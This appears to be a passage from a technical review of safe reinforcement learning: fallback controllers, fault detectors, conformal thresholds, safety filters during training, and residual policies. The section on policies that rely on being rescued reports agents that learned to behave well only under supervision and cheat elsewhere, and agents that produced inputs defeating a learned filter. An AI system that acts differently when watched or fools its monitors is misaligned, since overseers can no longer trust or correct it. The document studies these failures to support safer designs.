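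Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a similar algorithm. DeepMind and Google tested it with the equipment company Trane on a university campus and in a large commercial building. At each five-minute step, the controller does the following:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 constraints on the equipment.
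2. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 further constraints, such as a maximum water temperature.
3. The controller rejects a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeds a limit. If the limit is 45°F, an average prediction of 44°F passes when the standard deviation is 0.5°F, but not when it is 1.5°F.
4. It usually chooses the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding one standard deviation. In 5% of decisions, it tries a promising but uncertain combination in order to learn more.

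Disagreement among the networks rules out individual actions, and the learned controller stays in charge as long as at least one acceptable action remains. Control returns to the rules if none remains, if the controller violates a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if either company's staff switch it off.

In three-month trials at two sites, the learned and rule-based controllers ran the cooling plant on alternate days. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found that the learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, particularly because engineers had tuned the rules before the trials.

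None of these savings came from the fallback. The Trane trials measured savings against the rules, so an hour under the rules' control saved nothing by definition. Any benefit from the fallback would come from preventing failures, and perhaps from making operators willing to try a learned controller at all. Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how often control went back to the rules or test a version without a fallback, so nobody can separate its effect on safety from that of the constraints, the local checks and the human supervisors. The rules too sometimes violated the constraints, some of which turned out to be too tight, so falling back to the rules did not guarantee that the constraints would be met.

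*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but not Google's data-centre system, because no public primary source establishes that it used a reinforcement-learning controller rather than predictive control. Both systems choose actions using learned predictions that may be wrong, so the case for a fallback is much the same for each.

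### No detector catches every fault

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine control. It measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a moment after a fault began than to the same moment in a normal run. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

A detector that predicts the lander's next state and measures the error had the best average, 0.874. But it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise the alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in a set of normal runs. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings averaged 0.839 and needed only 49 steps. It was the best at spotting corrupted sensor readings, but much weaker when readings arrived late. When the main engine responded abnormally, no detector exceeded 0.636. These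 figures come from one task and one trained policy, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Some monitors therefore combine signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for both repeated unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next action. It recognises unfamiliar observations by training one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is good on data like the training data and tends to be poor on anything else. Some monitors still use disagreement among value networks, including the one in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025).

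### Setting the threshold from past errors

*Conformal calibration* chooses a monitor's threshold from recorded errors, without assuming they follow a particular distribution. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) applied it to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on images from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position from a camera. The fallback is to brake to a stop, which requires no camera.

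The researchers recorded 100 runs in varied weather and noted a novelty detector's score whenever the position estimate became unacceptably wrong. For example, with 99 such faults on record, a monitor meant to miss about 5% of faults raises the alarm when the current score is above the fifth-lowest of the 99. If new faults resemble the recorded ones, a new fault's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it will rarely be among the lowest. The probability of a miss is then provably at most 5% plus 1/(99 + 1), or 6%.

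In 900 further runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. The bound holds even if the novelty detector is poor, but a poor detector would cause more false alarms, which the bound does not limit. The bound weakens if conditions differ from those in the recorded runs, so engineers can calibrate the monitor only for kinds of unfamiliar conditions that they have already sampled.

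An alternative is to keep adjusting the threshold during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, do this for a controller that predicts how far each action will leave the system from violating a constraint. The controller may only choose actions whose predicted distance is at least as large as a safety margin. The margin is set to exceed a share 1 − δ of recent prediction errors, so a smaller δ means more caution. After each step, δ changes by

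γ(α − L)

where α is the target rate and γ controls the speed of adjustment. The loss L is

- 0 if the latest prediction error was within the margin;
- 1 if the error exceeded the margin but the system violated no constraint;
- 1 + βc if the system violated a constraint, where c is the severity of the violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity counts.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 100, each accurate prediction raises δ by 0.001. A violation with a severity of 0.05 has a loss of 6 and lowers δ by 0.059. If δ was 0.1, the margin now exceeds about 96% of recent errors instead of 90%, and undoing the change takes 59 accurate predictions. Standard adaptive methods ignore severity, so they would lower δ by only 0.009.

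Wu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the share of steps with a violation is at most α, and the average severity per step, counting steps without a violation as zero, is at most α/β. In the example, these limits are 10% and 0.001. The proof adds up the changes to δ. Since δ stays within a fixed range, the average loss must approach α. Every violation involves an error larger than the margin, so its loss is at least 1 and at least βc, which gives the two limits.

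In a simulation of a car in a valley, violations occurred in 1.53% of steps with these settings, compared with 5.98% for the standard method. Average severity fell from 0.0038 to 0.0008, but task performance was about 7% worse.

The guarantee is much weaker than a floor that holds on every run. Violations may come in clusters, and the bound is loose at first. With the settings above, it allows violations in up to 21% of the first 1,000 steps. The method also needs violations, or at least large errors, to learn from, so it is unsuitable where a single violation is a fatal crash. It also assumes that some action always satisfies the margin, however wide the margin becomes. Wu and colleagues suggest that a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering can provide such an action. The method therefore relies on a fallback whose safety somebody has to establish separately.

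### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector mostly raises false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in only 1% of normal situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, 100,000 situations include 100 hazards and 99,900 normal cases. The detector raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

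pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of situations that are hazardous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Real detectors can be much worse. For a severe change in the lander's dynamics, the best detector Mittag and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 17% when set to detect 95% of faulty moments. If one moment in 1,000 were faulty, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

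The same arithmetic applies to the taxiing experiment. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. But Sinha and colleagues tested the fallback in a mix of conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. At an airport with mostly clear skies, the same monitor would have fewer real faults to detect, and even a small false-alarm rate could account for most of the stops.

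Waiting for several alarms in a row helps, as in the streaming experiment. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut the expected number of false alarms in the example from 999 to 0.1 while still detecting 97 of the 100 hazards. But successive readings are rarely independent. An unusual but harmless stretch of road that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. Waiting also uses up time that the fallback may need.

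How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary switch to the fallback does compared with a missed hazard. In video streaming, an unnecessary switch makes the picture slightly worse. A car that brakes to a standstill on a motorway for no reason creates a new hazard.

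## What happens when the policy is trained with its fallback

Engineers can add a filter after training a policy or use one during training. Using a filter during training prevents crashes, but it also changes what the policy learns, because when the filter blocks an action, the outcome comes from the replacement action.

### What the algorithm records after an override

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After an override, the record could contain either of two actions. Suppose the car is close to the obstacle, the policy proposes full acceleration, and the filter brakes instead. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record this:

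- **The proposed action:** the car accelerated, and then slowed down safely.
- **The proposed action with a penalty:** the same, but with a lower reward because the filter intervened.
- **The executed action:** the car braked, and then slowed down safely.
- **Both:** one record of the executed action and one of the proposed action with a penalty.

Recording the proposed action accurately describes how the car and filter respond together, but not how the car responds on its own. This treats the filter as part of the environment, as does the proof that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance.

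Recording the executed action gives accurate but incomplete data about the car. The filter never lets the car accelerate towards a nearby obstacle, so the records contain no evidence that doing so is dangerous. A neural network may then extrapolate from states further away, where accelerating earned more reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning with executed actions converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode it. But the proof requires the system to keep trying every action in every state, which a strict filter prevents.

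Recording the executed action causes a further problem for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so Krasowski and colleagues expect executed actions to suit them better. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty improved performance.

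### Why a policy comes to rely on being rescued

Without a penalty, training gives the policy no incentive to learn to brake. Near the obstacle, proposals to accelerate and to brake both end in braking, so they earn the same reward. A policy that always proposes full acceleration does very well with the filter on, because the car drives as fast as it can until the filter brakes at the last safe moment. With the filter off, the same policy drives the car into the obstacle.

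Penalizing interventions can make braking the better action for the policy to propose. If the penalty is too small, the policy may still gain more from speed than it loses in penalties. If it is too large, the policy may avoid useful states where an overcautious filter would intervene.

A policy can also avoid interventions without becoming safer. Langlois and Everitt demonstrate this with a task that an agent can do either in simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earns one point more in either case. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy, and aborts the task at a cost of 3 points if the policy cheats in the simulation. The results depended on the algorithm, and were the same in each of 100 training runs:

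- Q-learning ignored the supervisor. It chose reality, cheated and lost 3 points.
- A variant of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, took future overrides into account. It chose the simulation, where the supervisor doesn't intervene, and cheated there.
- An evolutionary algorithm, which simply searches for the policy with the highest total reward, behaved properly in simulation and cheated in reality.

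A monitor that a policy can fool becomes less useful when training rewards the policy for avoiding interventions. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier project in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

### An experiment with 880 agents

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how much agents depended on the filter by testing them with it on and off. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, filter, training configuration and algorithm. The algorithms were PPO (on-policy) and SAC (off-policy).

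The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. On the way, its speed limit falls from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

Each of the four filters either used a safe set written down in advance (*explicit*) or simulated a backup controller (*implicit*). Each also either switched to the backup controller (*simplex*) or only adjusted the proposed action (*minimal-change*, which the study calls ASIF).

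There were five training configurations:

1. no filter;
2. no filter, with a penalty for safety violations;
3. a filter, recording the proposed action;
4. a filter, recording the proposed action with a penalty for interventions;
5. a filter, recording the executed action.

On the pendulum, PPO agents from the third and fourth configurations succeeded in every test, with or without the filter. The filter never intervened in these tests, so the agents did not depend on it. The table shows how often the same two groups of PPO agents docked. The last column shows the number of steps per run on which penalised agents broke a speed limit with the filter off.

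| Task and filter | No penalty: filter on / off | Penalty: filter on / off | Penalty, filter off: steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 1 |
| 2D, explicit minimal-change | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 153 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 148 |
| 2D, implicit minimal-change | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 156 |
| 3D, explicit simplex | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% | 1 |
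| 3D, explicit minimal-change | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% | 6 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% | 1 |
| 3D, implicit minimal-change | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 78 |

The clearest case of dependence in Hamilton and colleagues' main results is 2D docking with the implicit simplex filter. For agents trained without a penalty, success fell from 92% with the filter on to 34% with it off. For agents trained with a penalty, it fell from 73% to 46%, so the penalty reduced dependence but also made the agents worse with the filter on. In 3D, the penalised agents did not become dependent.

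A policy can depend on its fallback even if its success rate barely drops without it. Unpenalised agents trained with the explicit simplex filter in 2D docked in 85% of runs with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run.

The size of the intervention penalty may explain why it worked better in 3D with the implicit simplex filter. Each step of intervention reduced the reward by only 0.001, while speeding reduced it by at least 0.1. In 2D, this filter prevented speeding, so the penalised agents' 108 interventions per run reduced their return by about 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In 3D, unpenalised agents had an average return of −33 with the filter on, which is too low to come from anything but speeding. The 3D filter apparently let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit, so penalised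 agents would have faced the much larger speeding penalty during training. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the intervention penalty.

Recording the executed action failed with PPO, producing agents that docked in at most 3% of runs. Even on the pendulum, these agents lasted an average of only 65 steps without the filter, which had kept them safe for all 200. SAC agents coped with the pendulum but rarely docked in any configuration, possibly because the rewards were designed for PPO.

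Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, partly because of the random seed. They recommend training without a filter and penalizing violations. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalizing its interventions. They rate explicit simplex as the best filter for training.

That ranking of filters is uncertain, because agents that trained and flew without any filter docked in 20% of 2D runs in one batch and 47% in another, under seemingly identical conditions. Comparing the same agents with the filter on and off is more reliable. Still, these are early results from simple simulations, and the last row of the table mostly reflects a bad filter. Agents trained without that filter, but with a penalty for violations, docked in 80% of runs with it off and 3% with it on.

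### Later experiments with penalties

A newer experiment found the same kind of dependence in a different task. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained policies to steer a point robot around obstacles and tested each in over 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
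| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter but without the penalty did worse, when the filter was removed, than a policy with no safety training. Adding the penalty removed most of this dependence without reducing success with the filter on. Training with the penalty alone worked nearly as well, but the robot had to collide with things to learn.

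This penalty depends on the size of the correction. One part is 1 − e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With σ = 0.5, this part is 0.04 for a correction of 0.1 and 0.63 for a correction of 0.5, before scaling. Another part grows with how badly the proposal violates the safety condition. The policy therefore receives a smaller penalty for a proposal that is almost safe, unlike with a fixed penalty for every intervention.

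Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way and ran it without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run there. The robot avoided obstacles even when operators commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps. These demonstrations do not replace the filter's guarantee, and in the simpler navigation task the policy still failed in 7.3% of layouts without its filter.

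An alternative to a penalty is to remove the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that switching a shield off suddenly leaves the agent "overly reliant" on it. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent begins to experience the consequences of its unsafe actions. This is suitable only for simulation, or for tasks where mistakes do little harm.

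### Training can also go worse without the filter

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda et al., 2026) studies policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save communication and computing but leave fewer chances to correct errors. If a filter predicts that the system will tilt too far, it substitutes a conventional controller's command and the shortest interval, and the policy loses 100 points.

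When Haroon and colleagues removed both the override and the penalty, the average interval the policies learned fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The quadrotor also strayed about three times as far sideways. Each result is an average over three training runs.

This test cannot separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty. Another comparison is more informative because it replaced the override with an automatically adjusted penalty. The resulting policies chose intervals 21% to 52% shorter than with the override and violated the safety condition up to 35% of the time. So the override seems to have helped in a way that this penalty could not, possibly by letting the policy try long intervals safely.

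The filter rarely intervened on the best policies under normal conditions. On the cart, it intervened in only 0.04% of steps, but this rose to 13.9% when Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass by 30%. A low intervention rate in training conditions is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe without the filter. Training with a range of masses eliminated the sensitivity to mass.

They also found that PPO worked badly with their filter, whereas Hamilton and colleagues had found that PPO benefited more than SAC did. The type of algorithm that suits a filter probably depends on the task and the rewards.

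### Adding a filter to a finished policy

A policy trained without a filter may perform badly when engineers add one. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four-legged robots that try to reach a line behind their opponent. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policies trained with a filter and kept the same filter afterwards, with no penalty for overrides. The filter was a trained network, so it offered no strict guarantee.

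In simulated matches where both robots had the same task, these policies won 76.5% of games and avoided violations in 90%. Wu and colleagues also added the filter to four kinds of policy trained without it. Violations became rarer, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 percentage points and stayed far below 76.5%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the filter reduced the win rate of the strongest of these four from 68% to 46%.

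Wu and colleagues explain that the policies trained without the filter repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, whereas those trained with it learned tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This explanation fits the results, but they do not report how often the filter intervened or test their own policies with the filter off. Those policies may therefore have avoided unnecessary overrides while still depending on the filter for necessary ones.

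Other studies also find that it helps to train a policy with the filter it will use later. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, report better performance with this approach in experiments with simulated and real drones. *FAITH* (2026) reports a lower return and slightly lower safety when the policy trains without the filter.

### When dependence matters

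Dependence on a filter is harmless if the same filter is always present and its assumptions hold. The filter's safety proof holds whatever the learned policy proposes, so only their combined performance matters. By that standard, the 2D docking agents that succeeded in 92% of runs with the filter on are better than the penalised ones that succeeded in 73%. Without the filter, the success rates would be 34% and 46%, so the filter would have to be missing in 61% of runs before the penalised agents docked more often overall.

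When a penalty has no downside, even rare filter failures are a reason to use it. If the filter were missing in 1% of runs of Yang and colleagues' navigation task, the policy trained with the filter but no penalty would fail in 1.8% of runs, and the penalised policy in 1.1%. A third of the unpenalised policy's failures would come from the runs without a filter.

The filter's accuracy also matters more when the policy depends on it. A car whose policy always proposes to accelerate reaches the edge of the recoverable set at every obstacle. If the road is wet and the filter assumes dry-road braking, the car may crash at the first obstacle. A policy that brakes early on its own rarely gets that close to the edge, so the same error might go unnoticed for a long time. Updating the filter can also cause problems, because the policy adapted to the old one.

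### Tests before deployment

Each way in which the filter can fail calls for a different test, most of them in simulation:

- **Remove the filter.** Engineers should run the policy with the filter on and off from the same starting states, and count violations as well as completed tasks. They should test the network they intend to deploy, since another training run may produce a different degree of dependence.
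- **Make it fail during a run.** A policy that starts without a filter may never reach the states in which a failure would be most dangerous. The filter should therefore also stop, freeze or respond late when the system is close to the edge of the recoverable set.
- **Change the system.** Engineers should vary the mass, brakes and sensor noise, first with the old filter and then with an updated one. The old filter reveals how much error the pair can tolerate, and the updated one reveals whether the policy needs retraining.
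- **Check the monitor independently.** If the policy trained with a penalty for interventions, a low intervention rate could mean that it found a gap in the monitor. The simulator's own record of distances and speeds can reveal violations that the monitor missed.

If the policy performs badly without the filter, it should never have sole control when the filter fails. The system should switch to the fallback as soon as the filter stops responding, so the fallback and the switch must work without the filter's software.

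## Learning a correction to a hand-written controller

In a Simplex system, the fallback is idle until the monitor rejects an action. In residual reinforcement learning, the hand-written controller acts at every step, and a learned policy adds a correction, called the residual. The executed action is

a = c(s) + f(s)

where c(s) is the controller's output in state s and f(s) is the residual. For example, a car's speed controller might request an acceleration of 1 m/s², and a network trained on hilly roads might add 0.3 because the car is climbing. Engineers write the part they understand well, such as moving a robot arm to a given position, and leave effects that are hard to model, such as friction, to the network.

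### Training the correction

Two groups published the method at about the same time. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, train the network by repeating these steps:

1. The controller computes its output for the current state.
2. The network computes a correction and adds random noise to it, so that training can discover better corrections.
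3. The robot executes the sum.
4. The algorithm records the state, the correction, the reward and the next state, and uses such records to update the network.

The training record contains only the learned correction, not its sum with the controller's action, so the algorithm treats the controller as part of the environment. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Residual Policy Learning* that training therefore needs no access to the controller's inner workings. The controller can be any program that outputs an action.

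A new network with random weights would add random corrections to a controller that already works. Silver and colleagues therefore set the last layer's weights to zero, so every correction is zero at first and the robot behaves as it would under the controller alone. The earlier layers keep their random weights so that training can change the output. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, tested the zero start on a real robot that inserts a peg into a hole. Training took 8 minutes with it and 16 without it, and success reached 100% either way.

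A policy that starts at the controller's level can get worse early in training. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that follows each action, and shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. At the start, these estimates are close to random. If the critic overestimates the return from a harder push, the policy starts to push harder, even if the controller was pushing correctly.

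Silver and colleagues reduced this problem by first training only the critic until its error fell below a threshold. Performance still dropped early in training before recovering. A stricter threshold made the drop smaller but did not noticeably change training time. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, showed a more severe case without a residual. They trained a policy to a medium level, replaced its critic with an untrained one and continued training. Performance fell as the policy lost what it had learned.

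### Robot assembly and six simulated tasks

Johannink and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The hand-written controller moved the gripper to the gap. The reward depended on how close the gripper came to its goal and on whether the standing blocks stayed upright and in place.

When the standing blocks were aligned, the controller succeeded in all 20 trials, with or without the correction. When the researchers turned the blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and in 15 of 20 with the correction. The network had learned to nudge the blocks gently into line, which is difficult to program by hand. Training took about three hours. Reinforcement learning without the controller learned more slowly and performed worse in the end.

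With only 20 trials, the combination's true success rate could be between about 50% and 90%, but the improvement over the controller is too large to be chance. In simulation, the network also learned to cancel a constant error that the researchers had added to the controller's output.

Silver and colleagues used six simulated manipulation tasks and gave the controller a specific weakness in most of them. The table shows approximate success rates for five of the tasks, averaged over five training runs.

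| Task | Weakness of the controller | Controller alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | Plans with coarse actions | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery block | Designed for five times as much friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up and place a block | Overreacts and oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with about ten times as much training |
| Pull a block with a hook | Sensitive to noisy sensors | 15% | 80% | Close to zero |
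| Pull varied objects with a hook | Designed for a cube on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | No meaningful success |

In the sixth task, the initial controller planned with a learned model, so it was not hand-written. Adding a correction improved its reward, and the combination matched learning from scratch while using less data.

The controller helped most in the hook tasks. The robot receives a reward only if it grasps the hook, reaches behind the object and drags it to the target, and random movements almost never do this. On the slippery block, learning from scratch reached a perfect score in about the same number of steps as learning a correction, so the controller mainly improved performance during training.

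### What the sum guarantees

These experiments show better average performance, but they do not guarantee a minimum. Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed controller provably brings the robot's own positioning error to zero, but only if one ignores the learned correction. Any guarantee for the combined controller has to account for the worst correction the network might output.

Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. The controller steers the car back at a speed proportional to this distance, and the correction r adds a sideways speed of its own:

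dx/dt = −kx + r, with |r| ≤ α

If x is greater than α/k, the controller pulls the car back faster than any permitted correction can push it out, so the distance shrinks. The same holds on the other side of the lane. More exactly,

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−kt) + (α/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The first term decays to zero, so the error eventually stays within α/k, or within any slightly larger margin if the correction always pushes outwards. For k = 2 per second and α = 0.5 m/s, this limit is 0.25 metres. A car that starts 1 metre off centre is at most 0.35 metres off after one second and 0.26 metres after two. A car that starts within the limit never leaves it. As in Simplex, the result does not depend on how the network was trained, as long as the correction stays within its bound.

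The guarantee requires a bound on r. Without one, the network could output r = 3x, the equation would become dx/dt = x, and the error would grow by a factor of 2.7 every second. The guarantee also requires the controller to pull the car towards the centre. If it doesn't (k = 0), a correction of 0.5 m/s can move the car half a metre further out every second.

The safety calculation also has to account for the bound on the correction. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 27.2 m/s, 47.29 metres from an obstacle, could stop in 46.24 metres by braking at 8 m/s². If the bound lets the correction reduce braking by 1 m/s², the car may need 52.8 metres to stop and hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The designers would have to assume braking of only 7 m/s² from the start, or apply a safety filter to the sum of the controller's output and the correction.

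*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a real robot's tracking error, meaning its deviation from the intended path, ends up within a radius proportional to the largest learned correction. The radius is smaller when the controller has a larger stability margin.

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) derives a hard limit on the correction from the controller's stability analysis. The robot arm has a conventional controller and an observer, a program that estimates outside forces from the difference between expected and actual motion. The observer misses fast vibrations and some kinds of friction, so a network learns to estimate the remaining disturbance, and the system cancels it.

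The analysis uses the controller's predicted cost, which is zero when the arm follows its path perfectly. In each step, the controller lowers this cost by at least c‖x‖², where x is the tracking error, and a remaining disturbance of size D raises it by at most γD. To keep the error within a chosen radius ρ, the disturbance must satisfy

D ≤ cρ²/γ

Halving the permitted error therefore cuts the permitted disturbance to a quarter. A wrong correction acts like an additional disturbance, so the limit is meant to stop the network from making the remaining disturbance larger than it would be with no correction.

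On the real arm, the learned correction reduced tracking error by 27.8%, and by 38.0% when the arm's base vibrated in a way that had not occurred in training. The guarantee depends on the arm operating in a region where the controller is stable and its cost changes smoothly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues assume this because they could not compute such a region for a six-joint arm. They also estimate c from data.

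### The price of a tight bound

A small α gives a strong guarantee but leaves little room for improvement. Suppose the lane-keeping controller has a constant fault that pushes the car sideways at 2 m/s:

dx/dt = −2x + 2 + r

Without a correction, the car settles 1 metre off centre. With α = 0.5, the best correction reduces this to 0.75 metres, and the worst raises it to 1.25. Removing the fault requires α = 2, but the worst correction then leaves the car 2 metres off centre. If the fault were only 0.4 m/s, α = 0.5 would be enough to remove it. A bounded residual therefore suits a controller that is nearly right, but it cannot turn a braking rule into one that swerves around obstacles.

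Experiments show a similar trade-off during training. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) added bounded corrections to policies that had learned robot tasks from demonstrations. If α was too small, the final success rate could be lower, and if it was too large, training took longer. But the exact value was not critical. Final success rates were similar for bounds between 0.03 and 0.1 when stacking cubes, and for bounds between 0.1 and 0.5 when pushing a chair.

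Yuan and colleagues also introduced the correction gradually. At first the robot almost always executed the original policy's action alone, and the probability of adding the correction then rose steadily to 1. With both measures, the combined policy came close to perfect success on every task when it received exact positions instead of camera images. The standard method, with neither measure, improved one type of original policy on three of six tasks and did poorly with another type.

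Later projects limit the correction in several ways:

- *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) uses a fixed bound of 0.3 for all three of its tasks, and reports the same trade-off between correcting too little and destabilising training.
- *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) scales the correction down, because learning usually collapsed once the robot moved too far from the situations in its demonstrations.
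- *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a method that also penalises large corrections, except where the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and past returns suggest that its estimate is not too optimistic.
- *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) lets the network shift only the robot's target position, while the original policy keeps control of orientation and stiffness.

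In these four projects and in Policy Decorator, the original policy is learned, and nobody has proved that it pulls the robot back towards a safe state, so there is no known k with which to calculate α/k. The bound keeps training stable but does not guarantee a minimum level of performance.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a hand-designed controller for a walking humanoid robot. The controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a physical model and executes only the start of each plan. A neural network adds torques to the leg joints, scaled by 0.1, but the scaling is not a hard bound because the network can compensate by outputting larger numbers.

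In simulation, the correction widened the range of speeds the robot could follow by about 78% forward and backward, 12% sideways and 9% in turning. It also prevented knee collisions in fast turns, a problem the controller's plans did not account for. The combination could cross uneven ground despite training only on flat ground, whereas the robot soon fell with the controller alone.

A network trained with the same rewards but without the controller reached similar speeds by making the simulated robot vibrate its ankles and glide across the floor, which would probably not work on a real robot. Combining the network with the controller kept a normal stepping motion, but training took three to four hours instead of about 30 minutes because the computer had to solve the controller's planning problem at every simulated step. Tests on the real robot covered only walking forwards, sideways and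 turning, to avoid damaging it.

The learned torques often opposed the controller's, almost completely around when a foot landed or lifted off. A correction can therefore override much of what the controller does at critical moments, even when the overall motion still looks like the controller's.

The method can also help when the original policy is a large network. Retraining such a network with reinforcement learning takes a lot of resources and is often unstable, so researchers freeze it and train a small network to correct it. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues did this on a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025). Success in picking up a woolly ball rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot time. Success in passing a package from one hand to the other rose from 23% to 64% after 343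 attempts, or about 76 minutes. The evaluators did not know which policy was running.

Ankile and colleagues observe that policies trained without the original policy became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. They say the main limitation of their method is that the combined policy stays close to the original behaviour and cannot discover a fundamentally different strategy.

Iavorskaia and colleagues later tested the same algorithm on a different robot and got very different results. They compared it with their own method, in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and the network learns from that person's corrections. The table shows final success rates.

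| Task | Original policy, 20 demonstrations | Same, with correction and human help | Original policy, 100 demonstrations | Same, with correction but no human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 100% | 84% | 4% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Inserting a lid | 44% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Routing a cable, two cameras | 46% | 88% | 80% | 0% |
| Routing a cable, three cameras | 70% | 100% | 92% | 0% |

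Without human help, training the correction ruined a policy that had succeeded in 60% to 92% of trials. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 for the others, so longer training might have repaired some of the damage. The researchers were also testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully than Ankile and colleagues did. Even so, the results show that adding a learned correction to a good policy can make performance worse.

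Human help alone was not enough. A simpler version had human help but lacked the zero start, the penalties for actions that led to a takeover, and the direct training on human corrections, and it finished below its original policy on all five tasks. In a separate test on the easy peg task, removing only the direct training on human corrections reduced success from 100% to 20%.

The residual method leaves the original controller intact. If tests show that the learned correction has made things worse, engineers can set the correction to zero and restore the old behaviour. During operation, doing so helps only if the system is still in the controller's recoverable set.

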